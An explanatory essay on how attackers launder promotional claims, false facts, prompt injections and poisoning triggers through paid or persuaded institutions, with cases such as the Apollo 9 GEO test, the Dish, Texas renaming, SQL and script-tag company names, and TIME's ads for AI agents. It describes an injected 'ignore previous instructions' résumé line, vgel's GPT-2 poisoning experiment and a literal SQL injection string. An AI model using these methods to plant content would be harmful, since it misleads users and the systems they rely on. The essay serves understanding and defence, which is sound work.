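# Laundering adversarial content through institutions that are paid or persuaded to vouch for it

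## What is this attack, and how does it differ from breaking into a source?

When someone asks an AI chatbot about a company or a medicine, it often fetches a few web pages and writes its answer from them, a process called retrieval. Other text reaches the chatbot earlier, as training data. In both cases, the publisher's name is one cue to whether the text is trustworthy. An attacker who wants the chatbot to repeat a falsehood or obey a command therefore has a reason to get the text published under a trusted name. The attacker can break into a trusted website, or can pay or persuade the institution that owns it to publish the text.

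This kind of attack involves four parties. The attacker supplies the text, or payload. The intermediary, which may be a town, publisher, software vendor or data supplier, places the payload in a vouching source and gains from doing so. A vouching source is one that others trust because an institution stands behind its contents, such as a newspaper, register or dataset. The relying system is the AI system that reads the vouching source and answers or acts on it. The user receives the answer and usually doesn't know about the deal.

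Suppose a manufacturer invents the claim that its kitchen filter removes all lead from tap water and pays a regional newspaper to run an article containing it. Content that someone paid to have published is called a placement. The newspaper's staff upload the article in the ordinary way, and it appears at the newspaper's address, in the newspaper's design. A search engine then indexes it. Google's spam policies for web search describe a general presumption that individual pages, including new ones, match the quality of the rest of their domain. The same words on the manufacturer's own site would start with only the manufacturer's reputation. When a user asks an assistant which filters remove lead, the assistant retrieves the article and names the filter, perhaps with a link to the newspaper, but the user isn't told that the manufacturer paid for the article.

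The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV filmed a real example of much of this chain for a consumer-rights programme that aired on March 15, 2026. The product was a nonexistent wristband called Apollo 9. Its advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). An industry insider working for CCTV bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on an e-commerce site and used it to write and spread reviews by fictional customers, according to China Media Project (2026). Just over ten fake articles led two AI models to rank the wristband highly within days, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

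The GEO in the program's name stands for generative engine optimization, which means writing and placing content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it. Caixin Global notes that the practice has a benign form, and that people in China call the abusive form "poisoning". According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*, the intermediaries in this trade are companies that publish articles in bulk and routinely take on such jobs. These companies have little reputation of their own, so the Apollo 9 test is better evidence for the effect of volume than for the effect of a respected name.

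### Four ways into a trusted source

Breaking into a source is the best-known method. Google defines hacked content as anything placed on a site without permission through a security weakness. The intruder may add new pages or put hidden text in existing ones, and often shows the altered version only to search engines so that the owner does not notice.

An attacker can also impersonate the source. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) describes an investigation by the research group Citizen Lab into a state-aligned network that used imposter web pages and made Canadian news organisations unwitting accomplices. A careful reader can spot an imposter page by its wrong address. That check fails when an attacker buys a source's lapsed domain name, because the address is genuine. Google's examples include casino content on the former site of an elementary school.

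Posting as an ordinary user requires only an account. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though the tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers tried. In June 2026, pranksters also got DuckDuckGo's AI to tell people, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) blamed the tool's dependence on Reddit.

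Paying or persuading the owner differs from all of these in that the owner agrees.

| Route | The owner's part | What a check of the source turns up | Who wants the text gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | Victim, often unaware | Genuine domain, unauthorised change | The owner |
| Impersonate | None | False domain, or a genuine one under a new owner | The institution whose name the attacker took |
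| Post as a user | Runs the open channel, often unaware | Genuine domain, a user as author | The owner and its moderators |
| Pay or persuade | Consents and gains | Genuine domain, authorised publication | Nobody in the deal |

Security tools check whether the right party published a text. A website's certificate shows that the visitor has reached the real domain. A digital signature shows that someone holding the institution's key signed this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. The server's logs show which employee logged in. After a paid deal, all these checks pass because the institution did publish the text. The text's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it, can list every server and signer accurately and still omit the payment. The institution also won't raise an alarm, as the victim of a break-in would.

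That leaves investigators with the content and the business relationship to examine. Google's human reviewers check whether a suspect page matches the design and quality of its host, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears on other sites, though Google says none of these factors is necessary or sufficient. If an intermediary edits the text and puts a staff member's name on it, the page would probably pass most of this review, and the attacker would also gain more of the intermediary's authority.

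The attack harms readers by lowering a report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. A newspaper's article is strong evidence if the newspaper is 30 times more likely to print the lead claim when it is true than when it is false. But if the newspaper prints whatever its advertisers send, the ratio is close to one and the article is almost no evidence.

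### What the text can contain

A payload is a promotional claim, a false fact, an instruction to an AI system, or a trigger phrase. People can read and judge the first two, but instructions and trigger phrases exploit how language models work.

An instruction works through prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly follows text in a document as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a résumé telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Language models process commands and documents as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them. The centre therefore sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever eliminate the problem, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The centre prefers to call the model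 a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

A trigger phrase works through data poisoning, which means planting text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. In *The near-infinite attack vectors of AI*, Breunig proposed in 2023 that someone could plant unusual phrases in free datasets and use them later to set off a behaviour, much as a hypnotist uses a cue. Breunig also noted that the attacker cannot tell whether the phrase worked until a new model ships.

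A small experiment shows the basic effect of poisoned examples, though without a secret trigger. In *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, the blogger vgel fine-tuned GPT-2, an early and weak language model, on about 52,000 question-and-answer pairs. vgel added 100 copies of one exchange that recommended a fictional program, VeryEasyHack, for getting into a neighbour's wifi, which made up 0.2% of the data. The model then recommended VeryEasyHack for robbing shops and for getting a flight to New York. Ten copies did not work reliably. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and trained differently. vgel also noted that an attacker could offer money to the poorly paid gig workers who write such examples.

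A willing intermediary will probably accept promotional claims most readily. Selling space for praise is an old business with price lists and contracts, and staff need not feel complicit. TIME already sells advertisements meant for AI agents. A trigger phrase may be nearly as easy to place if it looks like a brand name or a line of verse, because a human editor would find nothing in it to object to. A false fact is harder to place because others can check it, exposure would damage the trust the institution sells, and a lawsuit may follow. An attacker may therefore do better to persuade the intermediary that the claim is true. An open instruction to ignore earlier commands has no innocent reading, and hiding it in white text on a white background breaks Google's rules and puts the host's search ranking at risk. All this assumes that someone reads the text before publication, and a bulk publisher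 that reads nothing may accept any of it.

### Information laundering

Disinformation researchers called this kind of thing information laundering before chatbots were common. *Online Information Laundering* (Meleshevich and Schafer, 2018), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, compares the spread of Russian disinformation to money laundering and uses the same three stages. In placement, someone first posts the misleading information, often from an account that hides its owner. (Unlike placement in advertising, this need not involve payment.) In layering, the information passes through intermediaries and repeated citations towards more credible outlets, which obscures its origin. In integration, trusted news sources adopt it or large numbers of real users spread it.

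Meleshevich and Schafer's main example of layering is the release of emails that hackers stole from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. US intelligence officials concluded that Russian intelligence released the emails through two invented personas and WikiLeaks. Meleshevich and Schafer argue that if the emails had appeared on a Russian website, readers would have seen a hostile act or suspected a forgery.

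Carrasco Rodríguez (2020), in *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region*, turned the metaphor into a research method for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and applied it to 32 cases involving 570 actors. She lists eight techniques, including "smurfing", in which one actor controls many accounts or sites that seem independent. The invented reviewers of the Apollo 9 fit that description well. She also found that some participants take part unknowingly.

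The two papers define laundering differently. For Carrasco Rodríguez, intermediaries must distort the information for it to count as laundering, and repeating it unchanged is "source magnification". Meleshevich and Schafer emphasise the credibility that information gains as it moves. A newspaper that prints an advertiser's text word for word launders it only in Meleshevich and Schafer's sense. Such a deal also shortens the process, because the attacker starts on a credible site instead of working up from an anonymous account. When an assistant repeats the text, integration can follow without any journalist adopting the story.

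Banks respond to money laundering by asking where a customer's funds came from, and Meleshevich and Schafer urged social media companies to ask the same about advertisements and new accounts. A payment leaves a record even when the published text does not, but that record is in the financial accounts of the two parties to the deal.

### A website with no institution behind it

Paying for an institution's name is worthwhile only if it achieves more than an attacker can get for free. In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed how much an attacker can get for free. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never happened. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results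 were repeating the ranking, according to an account quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Some of the chatbots noted that the page might be a joke, but they seemed to take it more seriously after Germain added a line saying it was not satire.

Despite the title of Schneier's post, the speed suggests retrieval rather than training, since developers do not retrain and release their models overnight. The assistants also had nothing to compare with Germain's page, because no other page ranked journalists by hot-dog eating. Similarly, there were no competing pages about the made-up concept in Southern's report.

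Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributed this mainly to the accumulated coverage of his claim, including a BBC article that repeated it in order to say it was false. This is one anecdote, and the explanation is his guess. If he is right, a known outlet's name helps a claim prevail over competing ones, even when the outlet is debunking it.

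A proper test of the guess would compare attack success rates (the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted) for the same text with and without an institution's name on it. The free methods can already do harm. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used poisoned AI Overviews to pose as a professional football player in an alleged fraud that took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

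### Where sponsorship ends

Most paid content is not an attack. Google considers buying and selling links a normal part of the web's economy and allows it if the publisher tags the links as sponsored or tells search engines not to follow them. It also allows advertorials that a publication promotes to its own readers. It objects to outside content that a site hosts mainly because of the ranking the site has already earned. One of its examples is a business publication carrying an unsigned article about CBD oils that was copied from a marketplace and isn't linked from any of the publication's own sections. Google would probably accept a coupon section that a publisher labels, curates and runs with a commercial partner.

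In May 2026, Gizmodo reported, Google extended its definition of spam to cover attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers. The European Commission had been investigating Google's older rule about borrowed reputation since November 2025, because the rule appeared to hit a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google gave way in August 2026, and its penalties under the rule no longer affect what people in the European Economic Area see, although it may still rank the sponsored part of a site separately from the rest. A Commission spokesman said the rule had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google warned that too broad a reading of EU law could stop it from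 dealing with real threats to its search results.

The two sides are arguing about search rankings, but their disagreement also applies to AI answers. CIMA finds nothing close to an international consensus on where ordinary media business ends and unethical concealment of sources begins. A workable rule is that sponsorship becomes an attack when the payment buys an institution's apparent endorsement and the system relying on that endorsement cannot detect the payment. Hidden instructions and trigger phrases count as attacks under any such rule, regardless of how the page is labeled.

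Labels do not resolve the remaining cases. The tag that marks a sponsored link affects how a search engine treats the link but does not mark the sentence beside it, which an assistant may quote without any label. Some deals are also public and produce a true record, as when a Texas town renamed itself Dish in return for free satellite television.

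## What does it cost to buy a name in an official record?

The town of Dish, Texas, in ranch country north of Fort Worth, was called Clark until November 2005. L. E. Clark collected the signatures to incorporate it in 2000 and gave it his name when the county needed one for the ballot, according to The New York Times' *Marketing Deal Gives a Small Town an Identity Crisis* (2013). In May 2005 he lost the mayor's office by one vote to Bill Merritt, a property developer. That August a resident told Merritt that EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network satellite service, was offering free television to a town that took the network's name. About half a dozen communities answered the offer, according to Chief Marketer's *How Do You Get a Town to Change Its Name?*, and the town of Clark was one of two finalists, according to Next TV's *Welcome to Dish, Texas*.

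Both members of Clark's town council voted for the deal. The town had 55 homes and about 125 residents. Each household, including any that moved in later, would get a basic package of channels for ten years, with installation and a receiver that could record programmes. In return, the town would change its name permanently and replace about a dozen signs. Two accounts of attendance at the meeting differ, though both may be right in a town that small. Next TV called the meeting crowded, while the radio station KPEL 96.5, relying on the travel site Roadside America, put attendance at 12.

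No town is known to have changed its name to attack an AI system. Dish Network wanted publicity and made its deal openly. Such deals are still useful evidence because in each one an outsider chose words that a public body made official, and reporters recorded the terms. Prices for less public arrangements are much harder to find.

### What the company paid and what the town got

Dish Network put the cost of ten years' service at about $4,500 a home. For 55 homes that comes to $247,500, which is $24,750 a year, or about $1,980 per resident over the ten years. Adweek's *Texas Town Turns On and Into Dish* gave the company's total as about $250,000, which is probably the same estimate rounded up.

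The real cost could have been lower, because the company was counting the value of its own product and residents still had to pay for HBO or extra equipment. One man told The New York Times in 2013 that his bill was about $36 a month. At that rate he would pay the company $4,320 over ten years, nearly the whole stated value of the gift. L. E. Clark, who disliked the new name but took the deal, was paying almost $84 a month. Some households never signed up, because they weren't interested or already subscribed to the rival service DirecTV. But the town had grown to 201 people by the census the Times cited, and the newcomers qualified too.

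The publicity began within days of the vote, when Merritt gave a live interview to a radio station in Melbourne, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Texas Mayor Dishes on Town Name Change*. The publicity didn't last. "You tell people you live in Dish, Texas, and they're like, 'Where's Dish, Texas?'" the council member Wester Draper said in 2013. The town still had no restaurant, shop or school. Another resident, Buddy Kinney, wished that Jack Daniel's had made an offer instead. Draper also said that when residents called to claim their free service, the company's agents did not believe them.

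By then both council members wanted to go back to Clark when the agreement ended, though the mayor, William Sciscoe, hoped to extend it. The free service expired in 2015, but the town kept the name, KPEL 96.5 reported. The company had paid for ten years. Spread over twenty years, the same $247,500 comes to $12,375 a year. An attacker would value that persistence because a town has to hold another vote and replace its signs again to get its old name back, whereas a newspaper can delete an article in a minute.

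### Other names and their prices

CBS News' *Texas Town Sells Name For Free TV*, published when Clark voted, lists several other places that had received similar offers. In 2000, Halfway, Oregon, agreed to become Half.com, after an online marketplace, for one year. The town received $100,000 and a computer lab for its school. Mark Hughes, who devised that deal, was in Santa, Idaho, in November 2005, trying to persuade residents to rename the town after a gift-exchange website. He told CBS News that nobody talks about the 3,000th website to launch in a week, but that a renamed town gives people something to talk about.

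In the oldest deal, a town changed its name for little more than publicity, according to Adweek. Ralph Edwards, host of the radio quiz *Truth or Consequences*, promised to broadcast from a town that took the show's name, and in 1950 the voters of Hot Springs, New Mexico, accepted by 1,294 to 295. A company that dominates a local economy may not need to offer even publicity. The Japanese city of Koromo became Toyota in 1959 to reflect the carmaker's importance, according to Mogg, who mentions no payment.

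The table adds some names from outside town government, including two that a later part of this section describes.

| Name | What the buyer offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, Texas, to Dish (2005) | Television service that the company valued at about $247,500 | Paid for ten years; the name remained afterwards |
| Halfway, Oregon, to Half.com (2000) | $100,000 and a school computer lab | Paid; temporary, one year |
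| Hot Springs, New Mexico, to Truth or Consequences (1950) | A radio broadcast and publicity | Accepted by public vote; permanent |
| Santa, Idaho, to SecretSanta.com | Terms not reported | Under consideration in November 2005 |
| Biggs, California, to Got Milk? (2003) | A milk museum and money for the school | Refused by residents |
| Boca Chica Beach, Texas, to Cyber Beach | Nothing; applications are free | Refused by a federal committee in 2026 |
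| A British company name containing a script tag (2020) | A registration fee of about $15 | Registered, then replaced |
| A monkey species, named for the casino site GoldenPalace.com | $650,000 | Paid |
| A star, through the International Star Registry | A fee to a private company | Unofficial; an entry in the company's own book |

The prices in the table have little to do with how official a name is. Half.com paid at least four times as much for its one year as Dish Network paid for each of its ten. Naming a famous building costs far more than naming a town. In 2021, Crypto.com agreed to pay $700 million over 20 years to put its name on a Los Angeles arena. That is $35 million a year, about 1,400 times what Dish paid per year. The arena's name has no special legal standing, and its value comes from the people who hear it in sports broadcasts.

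Advertisers pay for an audience, so a legal name is cheap in an obscure place where few people will see it. An attacker who wants to reach software doesn't need a human audience, because a program that reads a government list of places can find a town of 125 people as easily as a famous arena. If AI systems give extra weight to official records, the attacker can get what matters most, a name in the record, at a low price.

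A name is too short for most payloads. It can carry a brand or an odd phrase, but not an argument that a filter removes lead from water. It could also trigger a planted behaviour in a model, but the training examples that teach the behaviour would have to come from somewhere else.

### How two votes become many records

In the United States, state law determines how a town gets its name, and the federal government adopts the result. The U.S. Board on Geographic Names standardises names for federal use. Its *Principles, Policies, and Procedures* (2016) requires it to publish town names that other authorities have set. The Board reviews a town name only when federal sources conflict, which is rare. The federal government therefore had no reason to ask why Clark's two council members voted as they did.

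The U.S. Board on Geographic Names publishes names through the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), the federal government's only official list of placenames. GNIS holds more than 2.2 million features, according to *U.S. Board on Geographic Names & DOI Efforts to reconcile derogatory geographic names*, a 2023 presentation by the Board's chair, Tischler. Staff regularly extract names from GNIS for the government's digital map of the country. The names then pass to topographic maps, Forest Service maps, national park brochures and nautical charts, as the Board's *Guidance on Name Proposals* explains. Some agencies update their products within weeks, while others take years.

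The census counted the people of Dish under that name, but in 2013 most of them gave the neighbouring town of Justin as their mailing address. One of these residents, whose children would have been in the school district of a third town, Ponder, told the Times that in his opinion Dish didn't exist. A dataset built from postal addresses could therefore show very little of Dish.

Nobody outside the federal government has to use the Board's names, although the Board encourages it. The United States also gives map editors abroad guidance on its official names, such as the UN Group of Experts on Geographical Names' *U.S. Toponymic guidelines for map and other editors, for international use* (2025). Commercial mapmakers and Wikipedia's volunteer editors can consult GNIS for free, and they have little reason to check a road sign in Texas in person.

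An assistant asked whether Texas has a town called Dish might retrieve a federal map, a census table, an encyclopedia article and a commercial map. All four agree, and they come from publishers with separate reputations, none of which took money from Dish Network. But each publisher probably copied the name from an official list, or from someone else who had. Their agreement shows that the copying worked, but it adds little evidence about the original decision, which two people made on one evening.

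In this case the copies are right, because the vote made the name correct. A map that still showed Clark would be out of date. The same process is more dangerous for statements that no vote can make true. Years after Halfway went back to its old name, its welcome signs still had the slogan "the World's First Dot-com City". If an official list had a field for slogans, that claim could have spread as widely as the name, and each copy would have looked like another publisher's judgement.

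News coverage of Dish shows the problem with claims that can be false. Adweek and Chief Marketer both printed a statement by Merritt with the same opening words, which suggests that they worked from one press release. The $4,500 and $250,000 figures came from the company. In 2013 the local D Magazine described the residents' second thoughts by quoting the Times at length. It credited the Times, but a system that only counted outlets would count two reports of the same complaints, even though both relied on one visit to the town.

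Such copying is easier to trace when the original contains a mistake. Adweek wrote that Truth or Consequences was previously called Elephant Butte, while CBS News correctly gave its old name as Hot Springs. An article that repeats the Elephant Butte version may well have taken it from Adweek.

Publications that repeat an official name can also change its spelling to fit their house style. EchoStar insisted on capitals, and the town officially became DISH. Broadcasting & Cable refused to print it that way, and the Times used "Dish" in its story while noting the official spelling. Such a change is a small annoyance for an advertiser, but it could make the purchased name useless to an attacker whose trigger phrase depends on exact spelling.

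When a name changes, the Board keeps the old one in GNIS as a variant, so a system that checks the variants could find that Dish was once Clark. An entry may also include a note on the name's history. But the Board's list of what an entry contains doesn't include payments. A program would have to search news reports to find out why the name changed.

A name can also enter the federal list by being copied from another source. Under the Board's 2016 rules, staff may add a name that GNIS lacks, without the Board's formal review, if a source the Board considers authoritative has already published it. The name must not conflict with an existing one or break the Board's policies. If the place already has an official name, staff record the new one as a variant. In principle, somebody who got an invented name onto a county's map could then use the map to get it into GNIS, as long as the staff didn't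 notice anything commercial about the name.

### When the name is the attack

Copying the name Dish onto a map is harmless, but copying either of two British company names could have done harm because they contained computer code.

Companies House, the British register of companies, must display a company's exact name if the name meets its rules. Dozens of websites and databases then import these names. In 2016 Sam Pizzey registered a company as `; DROP TABLE "COMPANIES";-- LTD`. The middle of the name is a command to delete the table called COMPANIES, written in SQL, a language for working with databases. If a careless program pastes a company's name straight into a longer SQL command, the database may treat part of the name as a new command and run it. This is SQL injection, an older relative of prompt injection.

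Pizzey meant the name as a joking tribute to an xkcd comic about a mother who gives her son a similar one. He told The Stack (2022) that he had deliberately made the code faulty. A reader commenting on Schneier's *An SQL Injection Attack Is a Legal Company Name in the UK* (2017) identified one fault, which was that the name needed a quotation mark at the front to close the text a program would normally put it in. Another commenter pointed out that someone in Poland had already registered a business with an SQL injection in its name.

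The 2020 company name contained working code. It began with a quotation mark and an angle bracket, followed by an HTML script tag, which tells a browser to fetch and run a program from another address. A website that handled the name badly would treat it as blank and then run the program. Security specialists call this cross-site scripting. The address belonged to XSS Hunter, a service that helps developers find this weakness, and the program only displayed a harmless alert, but an attacker could have put something worse there. The online application cost about $15, according to Security Boulevard's *Great British Prank*.

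The man who registered the company said he had expected no trouble, because the rules expressly allowed angle brackets and he assumed nearly every system would handle them safely. That assumption was wrong, and he later wrote that he was contacting every website that had triggered his script and had a usable security contact. The code had passed through an official register and run on other people's sites without anyone breaking into the register or bribing its staff.

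He reported the problem to Companies House and the National Cyber Security Centre and agreed to rename the company THAT COMPANY WHOSE NAME USED TO CONTAIN HTML SCRIPT TAGS LTD. Companies House said that the characters could have posed a risk to "a small number of our customers" and that it had taken steps to prevent a repeat. It also removed the original name from scanned documents in its files. Pizzey's company kept its name on the public register for longer, but by April 2025 Companies House was withholding that one too. The software developer Simon Willison noticed this and titled his write-up with the text now shown in place of the name, *[NAME AVAILABLE ON REQUEST FROM COMPANIES HOUSE]*.

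These cases differ from the sale of a town's name in that Clark's council could have said no, whereas Companies House was applying rules that the application met. That difference matters to an attacker. Companies House vouched only that a company existed under that name, but some developers evidently took its data to be safe as well. One commenter quoted by Security Boulevard described the faulty reasoning as "I can trust the data because its coming from a state agency."

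In 2022 the British government's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill proposed giving Companies House new powers to refuse such names. Pizzey thought a legal basis for refusal would help a little, but that the real remedy was for people to use the data securely. He also wondered how officials would recognise a bad name, and suggested, as a next project, seeing how normal he could make a malicious company name look.

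Registrars can screen names for attacks on databases and web pages more easily than for attacks on language models. SQL and HTML attacks need telltale punctuation, which a registrar can ban. A programmer can also "escape" the punctuation, marking it so that the receiving program treats it as ordinary text. But an instruction to a language model can consist entirely of ordinary words, as in a company called Recommend This Firm First Ltd. A ban on angle brackets would not block that name, though a current assistant would probably ignore such a short, crude command.

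Pizzey expected other government datasets to be easier to manipulate than the company register, because fewer people look at them. He gave the example of data.gov.uk, where many public bodies publish their data. He said he had no idea who was using much of it, but assumed that some of it supported important work.

### Who can refuse a name

The Board on Geographic Names has the strictest rules among the bodies described here. It usually rejects a name whose main purpose seems to be promoting a product or business. If staff suspect that a proposal is commercial, they ask about trademarks and for evidence that the name isn't meant as publicity. The Board makes exceptions for old commercial associations, such as Harpers Ferry in West Virginia. It also discourages long names and accepts only characters on an approved list, except in names that tribes give to features entirely on their own land.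 These limits would make it hard for an attacker to fit a sentence into a name.

Anyone can propose a name for free. The review takes at least six months. Staff research the proposal and put it on a public list, and the Board asks local governments, tribes, state naming authorities and land agencies for their views. It gives the most weight to local use and acceptance. It gives petitions less weight because it cannot verify them, and it treats websites as weaker evidence unless a government runs them. Preferring government websites makes sense for a board trying to establish local usage, but it would favour a buyer who had already persuaded a county or town.

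An application made in November 2024 tested these rules. Josh Hazel, a Mississippi man who belongs to a group of SpaceX fans, asked to rename Boca Chica Beach in Texas as Cyber Beach. The group gathers there in Tesla Cybertrucks to watch the company's rockets. *Vicente Gonzalez files bill to stop Boca Chica Beach renaming* (Garcia, 2026) reported that the Board's Domestic Names Committee unanimously refused in July 2026, after receiving about 2,780 emails against the change and one in favour. According to Courier Texas, the Texas naming committee had also objected that people widely associate "cyber" with companies such as SpaceX.

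The refusal depended on people noticing the proposal. Vicente Gonzalez, who represents the area in Congress, complained that a lack of openness had almost shut local people out of the decision. His bill would set the beach's name in law and require the Board to notify members of Congress about name changes in their districts. Thousands of people defended the famous beach in time, but a name proposed for an unnamed creek in a sparsely populated county might draw no objections, and the staff would then have to become suspicious on their own.

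The Board's commercial rule also has a large gap, because it covers natural features and unincorporated communities but not incorporated towns and cities. Starbase, the settlement around the SpaceX launch site near Boca Chica, is an example. When the county asked the Board to apply that name to the unincorporated area, Board staff raised "concerns that the primary intent could be to promote a commercial enterprise", E&E News reported. In May 2025 the residents voted 212 to 6 to organise the area as a city called Starbase. Most of them worked for SpaceX, according to *SpaceX Launch Site Officially the New City of Starbase, Texas* (Burg, 2025). The vote may not have been an attempt to avoid the rule, but it had that effect because the Board leaves city names to local and state authorities. The rule never applied to Dish either, since it was also an incorporated town.

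The President and Congress can bypass the Board, since names they establish take precedence over its policies. The Gulf of Mexico became the Gulf of America for federal purposes after an executive order from Donald Trump. A buyer who could persuade the President or Congress would not need local approval.

Public votes are a more general safeguard, but an uneven one. In Biggs, a city of 1,800, residents overwhelmingly rejected the milk board's offer, and the city clerk recalled that some wanted to tar and feather the mayor for suggesting it. San Francisco's voters decided in 2004 that the stadium then called Monster Park, after a cable maker, must go back to being Candlestick Park when the contract ended. But a buyer can look for a place with fewer voters. In Clark two votes were enough, and in Starbase most of the electorate worked for the company whose site gave the city its name. Even a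 fair vote mainly protects residents, not the readers or machines elsewhere that the new name might mislead.

A public body that sells names may also find it hard to refuse buyers. In December 2016, the Los Angeles transit authority approved a policy for selling naming rights to its stations and routes. It withdrew the policy two months later because sponsors it rejected might sue.

Most of these deals also leave a public trail of meetings, ballots and newspaper stories. Dish Network wanted that attention, and it was a good part of what the company got for its money. An attacker would usually want to avoid attention, and would probably prefer a seller that can accept text without asking a council or the public to approve it.

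## How do publishers sell space in what AI systems read?

A publisher can put a sponsor's text on its website without a vote or a public hearing. Publishers have long sold this service to advertisers who want to reach human readers, and some now sell it to those who want to change chatbots' answers. They offer sponsored articles, reviews that earn a commission, and a new kind of ad shown only to AI agents (programs that fetch and read pages on someone's behalf).

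### Sponsored articles

TIME magazine first studies how chatbots describe the buyer, according to Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering*. Its partner Mobian, an advertising technology startup in New York, examines a brand's advertisements to work out how the company wants to be seen. Mobian then sends ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity up to 100 prompts about the brand and records the sources they cite. TIME scores how closely the answers match the brand's own message. Where they differ, TIME produces articles and videos for the brand and publishes them on its own site and on channels such as YouTube. It then tracks how often they appear in AI answers.

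Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, said the pitch to brands is "We can help you because of the domain authority of Time." He said AI systems cite TIME 30 to 50 million times a month on average. He would not give a price, but said the service would be part of the same packages as ordinary branded content.

Mobian looked at 750 brands and found that 17% of the citations in AI answers were factually wrong or out of line with the brand's positioning. A bank that corrects a wrong fee helps the person asking, but a carmaker would leave that person worse informed if its sponsored articles pushed an accurate but unwelcome article about a recall out of the answer. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, said it was unclear whether AI systems weigh branded content differently from journalism, and too early to know whether the service changed their answers.

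Other companies sell placement on many sites at once. The startup Stacker distributes sponsored content from brands such as DoorDash and Unilever to thousands of publishers, according to Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026). Its co-founder Noah Greenberg said that more mentions on third-party websites make a brand more visible in AI answers. As with the maps that copied the name Dish, an assistant could mistake the copies for independent opinions.

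### Reviews that earn a commission

A website that reviews air fryers usually links each one to a shop. If a reader follows the link and buys, the shop pays the website a commission, known as affiliate revenue. The manufacturer does not have to write or approve the review, so it has less control than the buyer of a sponsored article. The website still has a financial reason to prefer products that earn it a commission, and a seller could offer a higher rate to improve its chances.

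American rules require these sites to disclose the arrangement on the page, but Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, pointed out that the disclosure almost never reaches the AI answer. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, described how GetCited, a Berlin agency, tried to count how many of the sources behind AI shopping answers have such ties. GetCited and a research partner wrote 3,334 questions in English, such as which payroll software to choose. In April 2026 an analytics company put them to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. The researchers then loaded the cited pages in an automated browser and searched them for 22 markers of commercial content, such as an affiliate disclosure or an advertising label.

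They matched 106,758 citations to pages they had scanned, and 25.4% of those citations led to a page that disclosed affiliate or paid ties. Pages with affiliate disclosures accounted for 21.4% of all citations, and pages with advertising labels for at most 1.8%. If each page counts only once, the overall share falls to 20.5%. Because a single answer can cite many pages, 86% of answers cited at least one page with a disclosed tie. Only 17% of Perplexity's answers and 5% of ChatGPT's relied mostly on such pages.

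GetCited's business is placing comparison articles on media sites so that AI assistants will recommend its clients, and a high number helps it sell that service. Rijo called the 25.4% a minimum because the scan could not detect undisclosed ties. But GetCited said that correcting for false matches could lower the figure by a few points, so the true share might be somewhat lower or much higher. A disclosed commission also doesn't mean that anyone bought the recommendation.

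Chatbots are also damaging the affiliate business. Publishers can now influence a purchase without getting the click that earns the commission, according to a report that Owen (2026) highlighted in *Affiliate publishers are trying to put a price on AI influence*. Pachal cites a Pew finding that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on just 1% of visits. A review site that loses its commissions has a reason to charge manufacturers in advance for a place in its reviews, which would give those manufacturers more control over what the reviews say.

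### TIME's advertisements for AI agents

Ordinary web advertising relies on images and scripts that AI agents often don't process. The preprint *When Bots Browse* estimated that 80–90% of this advertising is invisible to agents. TIME responded by selling ads in plain text.

In June 2026 TIME began making copies of its pages in markdown, a text format that has simple marks for headings and tables but no design or images. On July 28 it started placing advertisements in these copies. About 70 AI agents on an approved list can read the copies, while other bots hit a paywall, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). The first buyers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association.

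Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes how a sale works. The buyer supplies a brief, and Mobian turns it into a list of questions and answers about the brand. People review a PDF of the text, and the client approves it. TIME then puts one of these advertisements on a markdown page, under a "sponsored content" label that names the client. A buyer can choose pages by subject, date or franchise, such as the TIME100 lists, which attract a surge of bots when published. TIME charges a premium but does not disclose the price. Goodhart explained why a brand might pay it: "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT."

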